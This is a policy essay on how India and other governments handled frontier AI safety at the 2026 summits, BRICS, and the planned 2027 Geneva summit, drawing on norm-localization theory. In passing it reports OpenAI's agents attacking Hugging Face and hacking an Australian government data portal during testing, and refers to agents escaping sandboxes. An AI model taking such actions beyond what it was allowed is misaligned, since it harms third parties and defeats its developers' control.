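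Trump and Xi planned to take the idea further at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. India is not a member of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected an exchange of best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anything like an arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

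### India abroad: the BRICS summit

There is little public record of India raising frontier risk in international forums after February. Its best opportunity to do so was the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. India hosted the summit, and the leaders adopted a 140-point declaration on the first day. The group has 11 members, including Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026).

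The BRICS leaders' passage on AI covers similar subjects to the New Delhi Declaration but uses different terms. The leaders called for better access to AI resources while ensuring "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and for "mitigating potential risks", as quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also named the Global South and digital public infrastructure. None of these terms appears in the New Delhi Declaration, which governments had agreed in the same city seven months before.

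India hosted both times, so it presumably did not object to the words themselves. The most obvious difference is that the United States does not belong to BRICS. This suggests, but does not prove, that Washington had the words removed in February. BRICS leaders had already issued a statement on AI governance, which they promised in September to implement, so some of the wording may be the group's usual language.

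The BRICS text added little on frontier risk. Mint's account lists cybercrime, malicious software, disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes among the dangers. It doesn't mention biological weapons or agents that act without permission, although the text came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders congratulated India on the AI Impact Summit, and The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that they linked AI to growth, energy and health.

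By October, Sudeep Shrivastava, an official at the IndiaAI Mission, had said that China and the United States should not set safety rules by themselves and that India and other countries should take part in the consultations, Ayush reported. In Paris, Modi had made only a vague demand for a say in governance. Shrivastava's more explicit demand came less than two weeks after the two powers had arranged to talk without India.

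### India at home: Mythos, a planned law and a missing institute

Officials in New Delhi were more active on domestic policy. Their attention sharpened with the arrival of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that could break into older software and get past existing defences. Anthropic gave access to several Indian agencies, including the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which handles cyberattacks, but they lost it when the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model.

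In July, S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's top civil servant, said CERT-In had responded by setting up a "war room" to practise on models that he estimated were 60 to 70 percent as capable as the frontier ones (Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*). It was looking for weaknesses to patch before the stronger models became available, and India was negotiating to regain its access.

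The government had also begun to plan firmer rules. In April it formed an inter-ministerial AI Governance and Economic Group, which is working on a risk framework and a proposed AI law. Business Standard's *On the anvil* reported in June, citing unnamed officials, that the framework would set requirements for frontier developers that serve Indian users and let the central government order a company to stop a tool in an emergency. If this becomes law, it will go well beyond the 2025 Guidelines, which found no need for a separate AI law at the time. Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a commentary published a year after the Guidelines, credits the government with setting up the group and a technical expert committee.

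The AI Safety Institute has made less progress. The government said on 29 July that it was still setting up the institute, according to The Free Press Journal, and had not formally established it by October.

A contributor to Hindustan Times gave several reasons for hurry. The armed forces are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, and the contributor argued that the company selling a system should not be the only one to test it. Other bodies are writing standards that India may have to accept, including a coalition of frontier laboratories, the working groups of Pax Silica and a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. In August, a contributor to Business Standard had drawn a similar lesson from the dependence of banks and other institutions on foreign models, in *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026).

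Indian ministers did not join the calls for a slowdown. According to Shinde, the government sees no reason for India to slow its AI efforts because they focus on applications suited to people's needs. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly said that India is more concerned with adoption and its consequences because it is not pushing the frontier.

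That does not quite address Amodei's position, which was that improvements in the most capable models should slow down. An Indian firm building a crop adviser on an existing model could carry on as before. India would have to wait longer for better models, which is a real disadvantage, but it would also have more time to prepare for them. CERT-In's war room shows that officials wanted that time.

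Some Indians went further. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called AI a double-edged sword and warned of cyberattacks and election interference. Prashant Mali, a lawyer in Mumbai, told The Free Press Journal that India may not build frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one". Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing firm AiEnsured told Shinde that he wanted a regulator able to delay a release, because an industry body could not provide independent accountability.

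### Risk for a few, development for everyone

In 2026, almost any country could join a discussion about access, skills or farming, while the American and Chinese governments and a few companies made the decisions that directly affect how developers build frontier AI.

There are good reasons for this division. The people in the small forums can delay a release or seal a test environment, which most of the 170 delegations in Geneva cannot do. They can also speak more frankly, since a precise account of how agents escaped from a sandbox helps other developers prevent an escape but would also help someone trying to cause one. Development needs a wide membership because officials in Washington cannot judge which language a clinic in Malawi needs.

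The division breaks down when a decision about risk is also a decision about access. The American restriction on Mythos is the clearest example. There are strong reasons to restrict a model that can break into older software, but the restriction also left Indian cyber-defenders without a tool for finding holes in Indian systems. No Indian official had a vote on the restriction. India had spent three years arguing about access at the summits, but a foreign government decided, on security grounds, the access question that mattered most to CERT-In.

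A small forum also tends to focus on its members' own fears. Washington and Beijing have a strong interest in preventing an AI incident from being mistaken for an act of war, but much less reason to ask whether a model's safeguards work in Telugu or how a country with few hospitals would cope with an engineered disease. Harm can also reach countries outside the forum. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Australia belongs to the testing network but is not part of the accord or the dialogue.

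Finlay's model for a better arrangement is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments founded in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. She does not mention that the Soviet Union stayed out until 1970, which is encouraging because it shows that a body with wide membership can start work before every great power joins. However, even small states have some bargaining power in aviation, because each country controls its own airspace and can turn away an unsafe airline. Few governments can keep out a model's effects in the same way.

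India is better placed than most countries to try. It is one of the largest markets for AI, and companies that want to sell there would have to meet its conditions, as they would under the planned risk framework. A requirement to share test results with an Indian institute would give India some influence over frontier developers even without an invitation to Shenzhen, though India would need trained testers to interpret the results.

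Exclusion also explains only part of India's absence, because India hosted the summit in February and could have asked then for the say that Shrivastava wanted in October.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), lists two priorities for the summit, which are to use AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

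Safety is thus back in the summit's stated purpose, as half of the agenda instead of one theme in seven. But the wording refers only to the safe use of AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer was involved, and a summit that kept strictly to use would not cover that. BAKOM says it designed the framework to stay open to new developments, so the Swiss could include testing and development.

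The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. Her task is to shape the summit's scientific and diplomatic direction, bring in prominent participants and encourage concrete results. At CERN, rival governments pay for shared research and publish the findings, which is close to what many scientists want for AI safety. However, those governments own CERN's equipment, while private companies own the leading AI models.

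Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, said in July that the summit would build on New Delhi and the earlier meetings. According to NDTV (2026), he wants "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", which the series has never had, and sees innovation and responsibility as complementary. Swissinfo reported from the Global Dialogue that Switzerland also aims to include developing countries. The summit will take place back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual UN event on practical applications, which should make it easier for ministers from poorer countries to attend both.

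Before the summit, Switzerland is holding a series of events called Road to Geneva, with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. BAKOM's August outline lists no requests from these groups, on safety or anything else. Elsewhere, Velasco and colleagues have called for a durable secretariat, and Finlay has called for a common scientific basis for measuring AI. Geneva would be the natural place for companies to present the concrete safety results that AI Safety Connect requested in New Delhi.

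The 2027 Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss government has said sponsors may contribute but must not gain undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Anthropic already presents its Economic Index as part of its contribution under the New Delhi commitments, as Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals* reported in December 2026. The Seoul commitments on severe risk set no deadline for Geneva, so the Swiss hosts would have to ask the companies to report on those commitments.

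## Three explanations of the shift away from safety

India passed up its best chance to ask for a say over frontier risk when it hosted the February 2026 summit. This mattered less if the summits would have dropped the subject under any host. India may have adapted the idea of AI safety to its own needs, it may have rejected the priority that other governments gave to safety, or the United States, Britain and France may already have been abandoning the idea when India took over.

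### How international norms change

A norm is a shared expectation about how people, companies or governments ought to behave. The clearest norm for frontier AI came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its core duties were for developers to test their most capable models for severe dangers, set risk thresholds in advance, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. When the New Delhi summit opened, the norm was less than two years old, and several of the companies that had accepted it had not published the safety framework they promised.

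In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya described norm localization, in which local actors rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who had found that the region's rulers borrowed Indian ideas of kingship selectively to strengthen their own authority. Local actors may "prune" a norm by dropping the parts that do not fit, as long as they keep its "core attributes". They may also graft it onto a norm they already hold.

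Acharya's main example is a security forum. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asian version of a European body in which rivals exchanged military information and accepted inspections. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) feared that the plan would undermine its informal way of working. Scholars at the region's think tanks helped rework it. They kept the principles of including every major power and not basing security on deterrence, but dropped the binding rules and the link between a country's domestic politics and regional security. The resulting ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with the United States, China and Russia among its members. Its measures were voluntary and it had no secretariat, but Acharya still counted it as a success.

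Norm contestation is open dispute over whether a norm is valid or how it should apply. Antje Wiener (2017), the leading theorist of the idea, argues in *A Theory of Contestation* that the people a norm affects should be able to take part in disputes about it. In an interview, *The Concept of Norm Contestation* (2020), she distinguishes reactive contestation (objecting to a norm or refusing to follow it) from proactive contestation (engaging with a norm to clarify its meaning or agree on how to carry it out).

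Wiener thinks dispute can make a norm more legitimate. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that disputes over how to apply a norm usually make it clearer, while disputes over whether it should exist tend to weaken it. Their example is the ban on commercial whaling, which lost standing as governments moved from arguing about how to apply it to arguing about whether it was justified. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison that also covers the prohibition of torture and the slave trade, reached the same finding.

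### What each explanation predicts

If India localized the norm, the three core duties should have survived in New Delhi with different wording. If India rejected the norm's priority, Indian officials should have disputed the duties or left them out. If the norm was already fading, governments and companies should have dropped it before India controlled the agenda.

That last prediction depends on when India's control began. India had argued for putting development first since its G20 presidency in 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so its agenda in the broad sense came before any decline in the summit series. But India could not set a summit's programme until after France named it as the next host in February 2025.

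| Date | Event | India's role |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ministers in Seoul agree to work on thresholds for severe risk | Signatory |
| 7 February 2025 | The Paris statement is ready, with nothing on frontier AI | Co-chair of the summit |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | None |
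| June 2025 | The United States renames its AI Safety Institute | None |
| June 2025 | India announces a shift "from action to measurable impact" | Next host |
| October 2025 | The seven chakras begin their discussions | Next host |
| 10 February 2026 | EU officials receive a draft of the New Delhi Declaration without the words "safety" or "risk" | Next host |
| 19 February 2026 | Companies make pledges in New Delhi that contain no thresholds | Host |

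The date for the chakras comes from sunilabraham.pages.dev's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page on a personal website.

### What India adapted

India came closest to localizing the norm in December 2023, when Modi suggested a colour-coded audit of AI tools. His proposal kept the duty to test and hinted at thresholds in a form that any government could explain to its citizens, but India did not develop it.

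Localization also describes parts of India's domestic policy and the work of the Safe and Trusted AI group. Acharya thinks a foreign norm needs credible local supporters whom others do not see as agents of outsiders. Balaraman Ravindran fits that description. He led the drafting of India's guidelines, which list loss of control among AI's risks, and he was the group's Indian co-chair, according to sunilabraham.pages.dev.

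The group's Trusted AI Commons is a clear case of grafting, because it attaches safety testing to India's existing policy of sharing digital tools. In the collection by Singh and colleagues, Tejas Bharadwaj cites it as evidence that India remained committed to discussing AI safety, especially among developing countries. He calls it the "AI Safety Commons", which is closer to the older agenda than the official name is.

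However, only the practice of testing survived, and its purpose changed. The tools in the Commons are mainly for finding bias and checking reliability, and the companies in New Delhi promised to test how well their systems work in more languages. Neither the declaration nor the company pledges included thresholds or a duty to hold back a dangerous model. The New Delhi summit dropped the main purpose of the Seoul norm, which was to prevent severe harm. Its outputs were voluntary, but that alone does not show a break with the norm, since the ASEAN forum was also voluntary and kept the main purpose of the European idea, which was for rivals to discuss security together.

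Localization theory also fits awkwardly here. In Acharya's account, local actors change a norm for use in their own region, and the original can continue elsewhere. But India was setting the agenda for the same summit series in which governments had agreed to the original norm, so its version replaced the original for everyone who attended. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had noticed that research on localization did not examine how local versions affect a norm's strength worldwide.

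### Priority without open dispute

Indian officials argued that delay would hurt developing countries. In September 2025, S. Krishnan of the technology ministry called AI probably the last opportunity for countries of the Global South to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", according to the Atlantic Council. Someone who accepts that severe risks exist can still agree with him, because his point was that ageing countries could not make up the loss later. Officials did not argue that governments were wrong to test frontier models or set thresholds. Abhishek Singh came closest when he said that the worst had not come true, but he also said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion.

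India expressed this priority in the summit's structure, where safety was one of seven chakras. In the months before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council objected that the other themes depended on safety. She gave the example of an AI farming adviser trained to be accurate on average. In an unusual season, it might give a smallholder a confident but wrong forecast, which could do more damage than a tentative forecast that was right. Her example is a good reason to make safety part of development projects, but it concerns everyday reliability, so a host could follow her advice fully and still neglect frontier risk.

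The declaration better supports the view that India rejected the priority given to the norm. Bharadwaj, who is sympathetic to India's approach, writes that India did not push to include safety in the text. India therefore let the core duties drop without disputing them.

This difference matters because Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's warning is about people openly challenging a norm's validity. American officials came closer to doing that when JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris and Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, although neither said that developers should stop testing for severe dangers. India had stayed silent, so Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission could call for guardrails in October 2026 without retracting an official Indian argument against them.

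Wiener's work also suggests a fair complaint that India could have made. In her fishing example, government negotiators help decide what sustainable fishing means, while a fisher at sea can only accept or oppose the resulting quota. Most developing countries were in the fisher's position when ten governments discussed testing frontier models at Bletchley. India was somewhat better placed, because it had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

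Proactive contestation would have meant asking who sets the thresholds, whether testers check safeguards in Indian languages, and what information developers owe countries without a testing institute. Indian officials raised similar questions about ordinary AI services, but the summit's main texts did not apply them to severe risk. That was a missed opportunity, because debating how to apply the norm could have clarified it and given more countries a stake in it.

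### The Paris statement and the renamed institutes

The Paris statement is the main evidence that the norm was fading before India took over. Its signatories used the word "safe" but did not discuss frontier AI. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue in a Brookings Institution commentary, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, that the New Delhi summit continued the Paris summit's move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

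The sequence is right, but it does not show that India had no part in the shift. Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, and Singh co-chaired its working group on governance. The change of government in Washington cannot explain much of the Paris statement either. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, only 18 days before the date on the statement, and by then the French and Indian chairs had been broadening the agenda for months. The public record does not show which of them wanted frontier AI left out of the statement, or whether either objected.

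The renaming of the British and American institutes is better evidence in one respect, because India had no part in it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the UK government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

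Britain dropped the word "safety" but kept the institute's duty to test for severe dangers. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and for frontier risk this seems to have been accurate. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited the *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from.

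Critics objected when a British government agency dropped its focus on bias in AI. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the narrower remit could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Bharadwaj describes its approach as friendlier to innovation, with national security as the first priority. He adds that such institutes now seek voluntary commitments from companies and test models for national security risks, including cybersecurity and biological threats. So the United States kept testing too, although under a voluntary arrangement developers decide what to do with the results.

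Britain and India had moved in opposite directions. Britain removed bias from its institute's work and kept catastrophic risk, while the Safe and Trusted AI group worked on bias and left catastrophic risk out of its main results. This difference is easy to miss because the word "security" appears in both the British institute's name and a heading of the New Delhi Declaration.

The claim that the norm was fading is therefore only partly right. Governments that could test frontier models kept testing them, through national agencies and a small network that still included France, but they stopped making broad public promises about testing at the summits. For governments without their own institutes, the effect was much the same as if the norm had faded, because the summits had been their main way to take part in the discussion.

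The companies' behaviour is stronger evidence of decline. A month after the Paris deadline, nine of the 20 signatories had still not published the safety framework they had promised, by METR's count, and OpenAI loosened its own policy the following month. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a norm survives violations as long as the parties to it still treat them as violations and most parties comply. Campaign groups complained about the missing frameworks, but Britain and South Korea, which had announced the promises, do not seem to have complained publicly. This was a bad sign for the norm a year before the New Delhi summit.

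### How much India caused

India alone chose the summit's name, seven themes and programme, and decided what to ask of companies, but the declaration needed the agreement of other governments, including the United States if India wanted it to sign. Ray argued before the summit that a host's priorities and resources determine what a summit achieves. This applies more to the programme than to the declaration.

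The BRICS summit of September 2026, which India hosted without the United States, helps separate India's influence from Washington's. Words missing from the New Delhi Declaration reappeared at the summit, but reports of the leaders' text mention no thresholds and no duty to test frontier models. American objections may explain why the New Delhi Declaration left those words out, but the priorities of India and its partners better explain the lack of thresholds and testing duties. The comparison is rough because China, Russia and the other BRICS members also shaped the text.

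Another host would have faced the same US administration and probably could not have obtained an American signature on a text containing thresholds. It might have kept the words "safe" and "risk", as Switzerland is trying to do with "safe use" in its plans for Geneva. In 2024, South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda without giving up thresholds, though the American government was more sympathetic then.

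A determined host could also have produced a second document for a smaller group. Britain did something similar at Bletchley with its meeting on testing, and leaders and ministers agreed separate texts in Seoul. The obvious group in 2026 was the network of testing institutes, which included the United States and agreed joint guidance on evaluations five months after the New Delhi summit. Kratsios's objection was to global governance, so his government might have accepted a technical text on how to test models for severe dangers.

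Acharya's history gives some support to this idea. George H. W. Bush's administration initially opposed a proposed Asian security forum, which one official called "large, unwieldy, and ill-defined". American opposition softened as ASEAN developed a modest version that would supplement US alliances, and in 1993 President Clinton made regional security dialogues a priority. But this change took several years and a new president, whereas a summit host has about one year.

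On this evidence, India caused only a small part of the decline in what governments promised about frontier risk. The largest drop came in Paris, and India shares responsibility for it as co-chair. India was much more responsible for the lack of follow-up on the Seoul promises in 2026, because it controlled the programme and could have included them.

### What India could have kept at low cost

The easiest step, asking the seven companies that signed both sets of commitments to report on their safety frameworks, did not need any government's consent. All seven had already published a framework or, in Cohere's case, a document METR counted as one, and they had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the host.

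India could also have had the *International AI Safety Report* formally presented to the heads of government. The United States had declined to back the report, but its lead author still presented it in New Delhi. Leaders could have received the findings without endorsing them.

Opening its own AI Safety Institute would have cost more, but the decision was entirely India's. The Atlantic Council had noted in advance that the institute was not on the agenda. Even a small staff could have begun to follow the testing network's work, and India would have had a stronger claim to join the network.

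Bharadwaj has proposed that Switzerland start talks on a CERN-like institution that would audit AI models independently and give developing countries and start-ups access to evaluation tools. Building one would be expensive and would depend on companies' cooperation, but India could have commissioned a study for very little. The proposal would have suited India's agenda well, because it combines access to technology with a say in how developers test it.

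Adding these items would have taken some time from subjects that developing countries had waited years to discuss, though the event lasted six days and safety already had its own working group. Mentioning the Bletchley and Seoul summits in the declaration would have been riskier, because the United States might have objected. If the declaration had included thresholds, the United States probably would not have signed it.
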